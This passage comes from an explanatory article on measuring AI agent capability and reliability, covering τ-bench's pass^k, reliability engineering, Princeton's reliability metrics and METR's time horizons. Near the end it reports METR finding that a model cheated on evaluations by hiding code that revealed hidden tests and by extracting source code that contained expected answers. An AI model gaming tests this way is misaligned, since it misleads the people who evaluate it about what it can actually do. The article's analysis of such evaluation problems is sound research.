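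The idea of trying is most useful when a tester can't find a set-up that stops the refusals. In the chemistry example, the 90% is a forecast of how the model would do if it answered everything, and it could be badly wrong if the 600 refused questions were harder than the others. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of queries. By the rule of three, a model that tried on 20 questions and got them all right could still have a failure rate of about 15% on similar questions.

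Their behavioural test has a more serious flaw. It discards any output that changes when the tester rewords the question, and mistakes are often less stable than correct answers. If a model multiplies four-digit numbers correctly 90% of the time and its errors all vary with the wording, the test would discard every error and give a success rate of 100%. But a failed multiplication is surely still an attempt to multiply. Long outputs are also hard to compare, because two correct programs for the same task rarely match word for word, so the tester has to decide which differences count.

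People who are clearly trying can also fail the test. Grzankowski and colleagues describe the Moses illusion, in which people who hear "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Some early or small language models did the same. Replacing Noah with Moses should change the answer but doesn't, yet nobody concludes that these people weren't trying to answer the question. More generally, Grzankowski and colleagues argue that a failure after a small change counts against an ability only if no equally good explanation is consistent with having the ability.

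Harding and Sharadin accept that their test is only one way of applying the definition. They note that for some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input matters, and that testers may have to look inside the model to tell whether an output was directed at a task. Their general definition depends on the best explanation of an output, so a tester could judge the whole pattern of right and wrong answers instead of passing or failing each one. That would fix the multiplication example, but the tester would have to use more judgement.

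Other researchers have measured parts of the same distinction without using the idea of trying. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI evaluation needs a theory of capability, describes a family of statistical models from educational testing. Each question requires certain skills, as 3 + 4 − 1 requires addition and subtraction. Someone with the skills has a probability s of slipping and answering incorrectly, and someone without them has a probability g of guessing correctly. Suppose s is 0.1, g is 0.25, and an examiner starts with a 50% probability that a person has the skills. One right answer raises that probability to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.25), or 78%, while one wrong answer lowers it to 12%. Five right answers out of five raise it to 99.8%. In these models, the lucky dart and the missed putt are both weak evidence. But the calculation assumes that lucky successes are independent, and an AI model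 that has memorised the test gets all five right without the skills.

*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) changes the task instead. It studies models that work with images as well as text, and measures how well they perform a step under three conditions: with no help, with correct answers to the earlier steps it depends on, and with wrong ones. Suppose a model has to read five numbers off a chart and average them. If it usually fails alone but succeeds when given the right numbers, it can average but has trouble reading the chart. The paper calls the success rate with correct answers supplied "intrinsic capability", which is close to competence at that one step. The method depends on the researchers listing the earlier steps correctly.

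A benchmark that gives every model the same prompt may suit one model better than another. Harding and Sharadin would instead test each model under the conditions in which it does best, as long as its outputs in those conditions are directed at the task. This is fairer for comparing capabilities, but a user who will send one prompt to whichever model is cheapest needs a comparison that uses the same prompt for every model.

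### Who sets the threshold

Harding and Sharadin give no number for "reliably". They say in a footnote that the threshold depends on the capability, and that for harmful ones, such as producing hate speech, there may be cause for concern if the model does it in even one situation. That concern seems justified, but setting the threshold that low would bring back the problem that the reliability requirement was meant to solve, because UNIFORM could also produce hate speech, with some minute probability.

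Whether a model can do something harmful is a separate question from whether it will. A hateful message harms its reader just as much if the model produced it by accident. The requirement that success not be a coincidence also matters less for such harms. A model that repeats a memorised recipe for a poison has not shown that it can design one, but the recipe works just as well. The useful figures for these harms are how often the output appears in actual use and how often a determined user can get it.

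The proposal also has difficulty with a model trained so thoroughly to refuse that it would never try to write hate speech, whatever the prompt. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, as it is of the person with the phobia, yet most people would say that training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest adding a requirement from the literature on human ability, that some action leading to success be practically available. For a language model, they would measure availability by the probability that it produces an output of the right kind. But this requires another threshold, for how likely the model must be to try, which they also leave open.

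## Customer-service agents: succeeding every time

A company that lets an AI agent handle refunds can't rely on one success in several attempts, because each customer has only one conversation. The company wants the agent to get the same request right every time it comes up. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a score for this consistency.

### A simulated help desk

τ-bench has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. The agent reads the company's written rules, talks to a customer, and uses about 15 software tools to look up and change records. Another language model, GPT-4, plays the customer from an instruction that the agent can't see. One instruction describes Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, and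 she wants to know both amounts. The shop's rules allow only one return or exchange per order. The agent succeeds if it returns the bottle, changes nothing else in the database, and mentions $54.04 and $41.64.

Yao and colleagues wrote each instruction so that only one final state of the database is correct. A program can then score a run by comparing the final database with the correct one, without judging the conversation. This misses some failures, such as when an agent breaks the shop's rules by returning the bottle without asking Mei to confirm.

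The agents ran at temperature zero and the simulated customer at temperature one, so the customer's wording changed from run to run. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best of the 12 models, with a success rate of 61.2% in the shop and 35.2% at the airline. Yao and colleagues also reported pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all k runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. In the shop, GPT-4o's pass^8 was just under 25%.

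The researchers read 36 of GPT-4o's failed conversations. In more than half, the agent had chosen the wrong item or given the customer wrong or incomplete information. In a quarter, it had taken the wrong kind of action, often because it misapplied a rule, and in most of the rest it had handled only part of the request. When the researchers deleted the rules from the agent's instructions, its success rate in this comparison fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the shop tasks, apparently because common sense was enough for most of the shop tasks it could do.

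*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports results for newer models on the 50 airline tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54.0% and GPT-5 scored 30.0% in the same general-purpose harness. These scores are hard to interpret because an agent that handled every request properly could still be marked wrong on nearly half the tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 review by Cuadron and colleagues that found errors in 24 of the 50, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions.

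Successors to τ-bench make the customer harder to serve. τ²-bench, which *MUA-RL* (2025) describes, adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer also has tools, for example when a support agent talks someone through changing a phone's settings. τ-trait, which *CAST* (2026) uses, varies the customer's personality over 218 tasks and adds telehealth. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested a customer-support agent running GPT-5.2 at the payments company PayPal. Simulated customers with different personalities, such as impatient or anxious, made five kinds of request, and each combination of customer and request ran 16 times. The agent completed bill payments and bank withdrawals every time. When customers asked whether they could get a refund, its success rate was between 88% and 94%, and its pass^8 was between 23% and 50%.

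### Why pass^k exceeds the average raised to a power

If runs are independent and an agent has success probability p on a task, all k runs succeed with probability pᵏ. For a benchmark of T tasks,

pass^k = (p₁ᵏ + p₂ᵏ + … + p_Tᵏ) / T.

Raising the average success rate to the power k gives the correct pass^k only if all tasks are equally hard for the agent. For GPT-4o on the 115 shop tasks, this calculation gives 0.612⁸, or 2%, far below the measured figure of almost 25%. If instead every p were either 0 or 1, pass^8 would be the full 61.2%. GPT-4o falls between these extremes because it nearly always gets some tasks right and gets many others right only sometimes.

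When k = 2, the average of p² equals the square of the average p plus the variance of p across tasks, so pass^2 exceeds the squared average whenever p varies. The same holds for larger k, because the curve pᵏ bends upwards. For a given average p, however, variation between tasks lowers pass@k. Dragoi and colleagues' two imaginary models both average 50%, but the one with p = 0.5 on every task has a pass^8 of 0.4%, while the one that always succeeds on half the tasks has a pass^8 of 50%.

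Like pass@k, pass^k is a weighted average of Cover@τ, the share of tasks on which p is at least τ:

pass^k = ∫₀¹ kτᵏ⁻¹ · Cover@τ dτ.

Here the weight is mostly on high thresholds rather than low ones. At k = 8, 83% of it is on thresholds above 0.8. An agent needs a success probability p of 92% on a task to have an even chance of succeeding in all eight runs, and 98.7% to have a 90% chance.

Pass^k also magnifies the effect of faults in the test. If the model playing the customer forgot part of its instruction in 3% of conversations, and those runs failed as a result, even a perfect agent would have a pass^8 of only 78%. In one batch of 40 failures, Yao and colleagues traced four to typos or ambiguities in their own instructions, which they corrected.

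### Eight successes in ten runs

As with pass@k, testers have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If c of n runs succeed, Yao and colleagues count the ways to choose k runs that all succeeded and divide by the ways to choose any k runs:

C(c, k) / C(n, k).

Agarwal and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. There are 45 ways to choose eight of the ten runs, and only one avoids both failures, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. They take this to mean that there is a 2.2% chance that the agent serves eight users in a row well. But if the agent's true success rate per run were 0.8, that chance would be 0.8⁸, or 16.8%.

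The 16.8% is the chance of eight successes for an agent whose p is exactly 0.8. The 2.2% comes from a formula that is right on average over many experiments but can be far off in any one. The table shows what happens when p is 0.8 and a tester makes ten runs.

| Successes | Probability | Estimate by counting sets | Estimate using (c/n)⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 32% | 0% | 6% or less |
| 8 | 30% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
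| 9 | 27% | 20% | 43% |
| 10 | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | | 16.8% | 28.7% |

Counting sets gives the correct average, but a single experiment gives an estimate near 16.8% only if it has nine successes. Using c/n gives exactly the right answer when there are eight successes, but is too high on average. Counting sets is the better method for a benchmark with a hundred tasks, because its errors on different tasks tend to cancel. Neither method is any good for one task with ten runs, because eight successes in ten are compatible with any p from about 44% to 97.5%, so the true chance of eight successes in a row could be as low as 0.2% or as high as 82%.

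Agarwal and colleagues' refund results show how much one run can change the estimate. With 16 runs, 14 successes give a pass^8 of 23% and 15 give 50%, so one extra failure could account for the whole range they report. Their perfect scores are also uncertain. By the rule of three, an agent that succeeds in all 16 runs could still fail almost one time in five.

### Eight different customers

Pass^8 measures success on one request repeated eight times, but a help desk's next eight customers will mostly want different things. If each brings a task drawn at random from τ-bench's retail tasks, the chance that GPT-4o serves all eight correctly is its average success rate to the eighth power, or 2%. This calculation gave the wrong value for pass^8, but it is correct here.

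Reliability engineers have used a measure of this kind for decades. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, quote the standard American definition of software reliability, which is the probability of operating without failure for a specified time in a specified environment. For a system that answers requests, the time becomes a number of requests, n. The environment includes the *operational profile*, which states how often each kind of request comes up in actual use. If requests arrive independently and kind i makes up a share wᵢ of them, then

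R(n) = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …)ⁿ.

Suppose an agent answers questions about orders correctly 99% of the time and handles exchanges correctly 80% of the time. If four in five customers have a question and the rest want an exchange, the agent serves ten customers in a row without a mistake 61% of the time. After Christmas, when half the customers want an exchange, the same agent does so 33% of the time.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply the definition to language models. They divide tasks into domains such as law and coding, and then into subdomains such as Python and C++. Results in one subdomain count as some evidence about others in the same domain, and the operational profile sets the weights. Their method also deals with uncertainty about p, which depends on the tester's prior beliefs. For the earlier request with eight successes in ten runs, a tester who had considered every value of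 p equally likely would now put the chance that the next eight runs all succeed at 17%. A tester who also counted ten successful runs on a very similar request would put it at 36%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore start from a set of prior beliefs and report the range of answers.

They assume that each task starts in a fresh session with no memory of earlier ones, and they say that long agent workflows break this assumption. Rabanser and colleagues doubt that the engineers' definition transfers directly to agents. They argue that nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose agent will meet on the web, and that people often disagree about what counts as a failure. That is a good objection for a general assistant, but it is weaker for a help desk, which has written rules and records of past conversations. The amount of testing needed is a bigger obstacle there. To have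 a 90% chance of serving 1,000 customers without a mistake, an agent can fail no more than about once in 9,500 conversations, and demonstrating that rate would take roughly 28,000 test conversations without a failure.

### Agents that sometimes succeed

Mixed results are common in other kinds of work too. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analysed records from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 office and technical tasks that take an average of about 20 rounds of tool use. Twenty-two models attempted each task three times, which gave 2,286 complete sets of three runs.

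| Result over three runs | Combinations of model and task | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Three successes | 286 | 12.5% |
| One or two successes | 515 | 22.5% |
| No successes | 1,485 | 65.0% |

Lee calls the failures in the 515 mixed cases reliability failures, because the model had shown that it could do the task. Lee calls those in the last row capability failures. Three runs are too few to distinguish the two. A model with a 0.3 chance of success on each run fails all three about a third of the time, and one with a 0.8 chance succeeds in all three about half the time. Many of the cases in the outer rows probably belong in the middle row.

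Lee also asked how a model's successful and failed runs differed. For each task, he listed the tools that most successful runs by other companies' models had used, then measured how closely each run matched the list. Successful runs matched it slightly better than failed ones. The two showed no clear difference in the first half of the run, but the gap grew towards the end. After a call to a tool that wasn't on the list, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off the list too. Lee concludes that runs fail by gradually drifting off course.

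The evidence fits at least as well with another explanation, that an agent makes an early mistake, such as putting the wrong date into the right tool, and uses unusual tools only once it is in trouble. Lee's measure records only the names of tools, not what the agent typed into them. Wrong details of this kind accounted for a large part of GPT-4o's failures in τ-bench. Lee acknowledges that some unmeasured feature of a run could cause both the unusual tool use and the failure.

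He estimates that a monitor could help by restarting the third of runs that matched the list worst when they were three quarters finished. In the mixed cases, this would raise the success rate of those runs from 44.9% to 53.7%. Nobody has tried it, and he assumes that a restarted run would match the list as well as successful runs do. An ordinary fresh run in the mixed cases succeeds 49% of the time, so about half of the gain might come simply from trying again. In live use, the mixed tasks also wouldn't be identified in advance, so the monitor would waste restarts on tasks that the model almost never completes.

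Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found a similar gap in agents that operate a desktop computer. Their GPT-5 agent completed about 78% of OSWorld's tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% all ten times. Since deterministic decoding had given mixed results, they tried to make the agents' strategies more consistent. Having an agent reuse one plan it had written made little difference for two of three small models. Plans based on the successes and failures of earlier runs worked better for some models. When the instructions had already been clarified, two rounds of this planning raised the share of tasks that GPT-5 completed in all three runs from 57.6% to 65.1%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's share fell from 67.3% to 66.2%.

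Feedback during the task had a larger effect. After a failed try, a simulated user who could see the grading explained what was wrong, and the agent could retry up to five times. The share of tasks that Kimi 2.5 completed in all three runs rose from 35.7% to 63.4%. It rose to 49.6% when the agent was told only that it had failed. These gains depend on someone noticing the mistake in time, and a customer who receives the wrong refund may not notice.

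### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton think repeated success is only one part of reliability. They took four broad ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people, and turned them into twelve metrics.

| Group | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
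| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when tools fail, when data formats change, and when the tester rewords the request |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines both |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm the violations do |

The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that had no known errors and 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of research questions that require web browsing and work with files. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. Further runs used five rewordings of each request, altered data formats, or tools that failed with a probability of 20%. The agents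 rated their own confidence after finishing, and a language model checked whether they had broken any rules.

Accuracy rose substantially over the two years of releases, while the overall reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Newer models stated confidence that better matched their success rates and broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Repeated runs still often had different outcomes. Most models coped well with failing tools, but many remained sensitive to rewording. On GAIA, the newest models were no better than older ones at reporting higher confidence when they succeeded than when they failed, and some were worse.

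For a task with success rate p, the score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², which is 1 when p is 1, 0 when p is one half, and 1 when p is 0. An agent that fails every task every time therefore gets a perfect score. Rabanser and colleagues intend this, because they want to measure repeatability separately from accuracy, and a company can plan around an agent that always fails at the same things.

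Rabanser and colleagues use the consistency score to track progress, but the score can fall when an agent starts to succeed usually, but not always, on tasks it used to fail every time. For example, an old agent might always succeed on 20% of tasks and always fail on the rest, which gives it an accuracy of 20% and the maximum consistency of 1. A new agent might always succeed on the same 20%, succeed four times in five on another 60%, and always fail on the last 20%. Its accuracy is 68% and it is no worse on any task, but its consistency is only 0.62. Rabanser and colleagues found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, and suggest that large models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more. But small models that fail the same tasks every time would produce the same pattern.

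Using only five runs also makes an erratic agent look more consistent than it is. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run should score 0, but it scores 0.2 on average because chance produces unequal numbers of successes and failures.

The formula can't explain the whole finding, because outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the overall score. But two of the three robustness metrics had little room to improve, since most models already scored near the maximum. The claim that reliability has lagged behind accuracy therefore depends partly on how the overall score combines its metrics. The results on rewording and on confidence are better evidence for that claim, because a model can't score well on either metric just by failing every time.

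A simpler measure of consistency would ignore tasks that the agent never completes. Dividing pass^k by pass@k gives the share of those remaining tasks that the agent completes every time. For the GPT-5 desktop agent over ten runs, that is 36/78, or about 46%. An agent that always fails gets no score instead of a perfect one. The ratio falls as k rises, so it makes sense only for a stated number of runs.

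### Is consistency part of ability?

Lee treats a single success in three runs as a sign of capability and consistency as something extra. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues measure capability by the average success rate and reliability by the chance that every run succeeds. Harding and Sharadin include reliability in their definition of capability, so a model that completes a task once in three tries may not have the capability under their definition.

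For a single task, much of this is a disagreement about words. Once the tester has fixed the task, the set-up and the success criterion, and if runs are independent, p determines the chance of at least one success, the chance of k successes in a row and the Princeton consistency score. Two agents with the same p therefore can't differ in how consistently they succeed. Across many tasks, two agents with the same average p can differ greatly in consistency, but only because they differ in which tasks they can do and how often. A claim that an agent can do at least 60% of a help desk's tasks with a p of 95% or more already takes that difference into account.

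Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that a sufficiently capable model would also be reliable. They argue that this holds only when accuracy is close to 100%, and that below this level one agent may fail on the same tasks every time while another fails on different tasks each time. This is a strong argument against reporting only an average, but it doesn't show that consistent success is a separate property from p.

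Their other metrics do measure things that p does not. Two agents with the same p on every task can differ in what a run costs, how accurately they report their own failures, and how serious those failures are, from a misspelt name to a refund to the wrong person. Some of these differences can be included in the success criterion. For example, if τ-bench counted a return made without the customer's confirmation as a failure, p would cover that rule too. The accuracy of an agent's reports can't be included this way, because measuring it requires comparing those reports with whether the agent succeeded.

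How much consistency matters depends on what the company can do about failures. An agent that handles 1,000 requests a day with an average success rate of 90% will make about 100 mistakes a day, whether they are spread evenly or concentrated in a few kinds of request. If nearly all the mistakes involve exchanges, the company can send exchanges to human staff. If every request has a one-in-ten chance of failing, the company can't tell in advance which requests to send to staff, and two customers with identical claims may get different answers. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable when it works unsupervised.

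The answer also applies only to the agent the company tested. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* that banks record a claim of reliability for each deployed agent. The record would include the agent's model, harness, tools and access rights, what it may do, and how much it may do without approval. Good average performance would not make up for failing a minimum safety requirement. Each claim would have an expiry date, and changing the model or giving the agent a new tool could void it sooner. A bank relying on 28,000 clean test conversations might have to run them again after the next model update.

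## METR's time horizon: the longest task done half the time

An agent's success rate on refunds doesn't show how it would do on harder work. METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, accounts for difficulty by timing skilled people on a range of tasks and estimating the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. It introduced this *time horizon* in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds on about half its attempts at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

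### How METR calculates a horizon

The current test suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that one person finishes in one hour and another in four counts as a two-hour task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR lacked usable human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

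Each model attempts every task several times, usually six or eight, and METR scores each run as a success or a failure. It then fits a logistic curve, which gives the model's success probability p on a task of human length t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

METR estimates h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Halving the length of a task multiplies the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by 2^β. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success probability:

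p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

On the original suite of 170 tasks, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. At 80%, 1/p − 1 is 1/4, so

β = ln 4 / ln(289/27) ≈ 0.58.

With this slope, each halving of a task's length multiplies the odds of success by only about 1.5. Going from even odds to 99 to 1 takes a little over 11 halvings. By METR's formula, a model that completes 289-minute tasks half the time would reach 99% success only on tasks that take a person about 7 seconds.

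### A simpler curve gives a different answer

METR's curve is not the only one that fits. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a model has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The success probability is then

p = 2^(−t/h),

and h is the model's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success probability. A model would behave like this if every task were a chain of small steps, all of which had to succeed. The constant-rate curve has no slope to estimate, so the 50% horizon determines all the others. Ord found that it fitted METR's 2025 data about as well as METR's own curve did.

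| Success probability | METR's curve, Claude Opus 4.5 | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 27 min | 93 min |
| 90% | 7 min | 44 min |
| 99% | 7 seconds | 4 min |

At a 99% success rate, the two predictions differ by a factor of nearly 40, and neither is a measurement. METR's original paper says its data were too limited to measure horizons confidently even at 95%.

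The 99% figure is also unstable when the type of curve stays the same. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Opus 4.5's horizons on the newer suite as about 4.9 hours at 50% and 49 minutes at 80%. These imply a β of about 0.77 and a 99% horizon of about 46 seconds. That is seven times the earlier figure for the same model, though its 50% horizon barely changed. Between the two estimates, METR had enlarged the suite and corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting.

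A few failures on very easy tasks can greatly change the slope. Alexander Barry of METR showed this in March 2026 by altering Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this only turned failures into passes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve dropped more steeply. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Barry also found that using the same slope for all models predicted results on unseen tasks better than estimating each model's slope separately, which suggests that much of the difference between individual slopes is noise.

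METR gives similar reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR would need many more tasks, and that these would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and time. In a separate METR note, one of the original paper's main authors estimates that each range of task lengths would need about 300 highly varied tasks. The rule of three gives the same number, since 300 successes without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 1%. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% were impossible to pass, no model could score above 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero.

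### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

Knowing how failures arise within a task would give researchers a better basis for choosing a curve. Ord changed his mind about a constant failure rate in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a curve that allows the rate to rise or fall. For every model, the best fit had a falling rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail in the next minute as it gets further into a task. He also noted that Hamilton's curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, although the two fit about equally well. He called 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

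But the failure rate can appear to fall even if it doesn't fall within any task. Suppose a model has a half-life of 30 minutes on half the tasks and 8 hours on the other half. It succeeds on 58% of one-hour tasks. With a single constant failure rate, it would succeed on 34% of two-hour tasks, but it succeeds on 45%, because nearly all its successes at that length come from the easier half. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that no curve of METR's or Hamilton's type, however precisely measured, can rule out a failure rate that rises within each task.

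Repeated runs of the same task provide better evidence. If the failure rate is constant, a model is as likely to succeed on all four of four runs of a task as on one run of a similar task four times as long. The task length at which it has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four runs should therefore be a quarter of the 50% horizon, provided the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. In an analysis by Merlet Echavarría that Zhao cites, the 50% horizon was on average only about 2.3 or 2.4 times that length. This suggests that the failure rate rises during a task, which is the opposite of Ord's revised conclusion.

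Zhao's results are mixed. On the original suite, the evidence pointed to a rising rate for all five leading models. On the newer suite, it did so for most of the ten leading models, but for none of them when the analysis used only tasks with human timings. Even a clear rise could mean either that the agent's errors accumulate or that a task's difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time it takes a person. Deciding between these explanations would require runs of the same task at several lengths, which METR's data don't include.

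### What a horizon doesn't mean

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. Models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR's note on limitations lists, first among the common mistakes, the belief that a two-hour horizon means a model can work alone for two hours. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could share them. METR wants tasks that are harder to split up, such as debugging a system in which each fix reveals a new problem.

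The figure does not apply to all work. When METR measured time horizons in other fields, those for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. Even in software, METR's tasks are neater than most real ones. They come with complete instructions and automatic scoring, and the people whose completion times METR used had never seen the projects. Someone who knew the project could finish sooner, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire or a freelancer.

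A five-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a manager can hand over every task shorter than five hours. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially when mistakes are hard to spot. A METR author adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work a model can take over, because the remaining failures may take people longer to fix.

The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 on the original suite ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and METR's author writes that he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

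### The latest values, and a model that cheats

Metavert took these values from METR's data file on 6 October 2026. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Range for 50% | Range for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h | 49 min | 2.7 to 10.4 h | 21 to 105 min |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h | 66 min | 3.3 to 13.6 h | 32 to 132 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h | 70 min | 5.3 to 60.6 h | 27 to 170 min |

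The last model METR added to its chart was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, in May 2026. *When AI builds itself* (2026), by the model's developer, Anthropic, gives the model's horizon as at least 16 hours. When METR added the model, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more than any public model METR had run in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. Sol's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts such runs.

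| Runs with cheating count as | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 h | 5–40 h |
| Nothing (METR discards them) | 71 h | 13–11,400 h |
| Successes | over 270 h | not given |

METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work.

Counting the cheating as success measures how well Sol can satisfy the scoring program by any means. Counting it as failure measures how often Sol does the job as instructed, which is what most users want to know, but it may understate what Sol could do if it didn't cheat. Discarding the runs resembles Harding and Sharadin's advice to leave out any output that isn't directed at the task. It also has the weakness they warned about, because the honest runs cover too narrow a range. Without the cheating runs, METR had no data for several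 of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR instead judged Sol's ability from the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI supplied, and concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

### Is 50% the right level?

METR chose 50% because it is the easiest success rate to estimate, though few people would delegate work to an assistant who fails half the time. The choice made little difference to the trend. The original paper found that horizons at 50% and 80% doubled at almost the same pace, every 207 and 204 days respectively. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend.

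That reply works for the pace of progress up to 80%. It is weaker for higher levels, because METR reads both horizons off the same two-parameter curve. METR's note on limitations says the 80% figure is not fully independent of the 50% one. The two horizons can also grow by different amounts. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon rose by about 40%, though the intervals are wide enough for chance to explain the difference. The level matters even more to someone deciding what to delegate today, because Opus 4.6's horizon is 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%.

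### Are the human times good enough?

METR's human times come only from people who finished, so a "two-hour task" is one that takes two hours for the people who complete it. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* objects that people had an eight-hour limit and that METR ignored the times of those who gave up, while it judged the models on how often they succeeded. Ord reads METR's graph as showing that its human testers succeeded on only about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half.

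METR replies that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, and that using one convention consistently matters more than which convention is used. Treating a failed attempt as evidence that the task takes longer would raise the estimates of task length, while hiring the best engineers would lower them.

The times are also noisy. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest probably rank there partly because their lengths were overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower those models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though Barry considers anything from no change to a 60% reduction possible. Such errors affect the long-run trend less, because task lengths in the suite differ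 by a factor of about 10,000. But most of the longest tasks have no human timings, and METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that a consistent error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent pace of progress in 2025.

Even perfect timings would be only a rough guide to how hard a task is for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 models and compared it with the time humans take. Difficulty rose steadily with length over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them into human time, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. The models' ranking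 and overall trend therefore seem more reliable than their horizons in hours and minutes.

### Too few long tasks

A horizon of several hours can depend on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in the original suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on tasks of two to four hours came from six samples, most of them cybersecurity contests. A company could raise its model's horizon by training it on such contests, without making it better at other long tasks.

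METR (2026) has since enlarged the suite and re-estimated 14 models on the new tasks. The results generally fell within the earlier confidence intervals. But none of the tasks is longer than 30 hours, and a small group of them can still change the result. When Barry left out the tasks whose descriptions are public, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from five machine-learning research tasks, and Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5 on four of them. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry thinks the scores are genuine. He considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says the organisation needs to build much longer tasks.

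### Half the tasks, or half the time?

A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks is an average. The model could have an even chance of solving each task, or it could always solve half of them and never solve the other half. METR's curve would be the same in both cases, but Cover@τ would differ.

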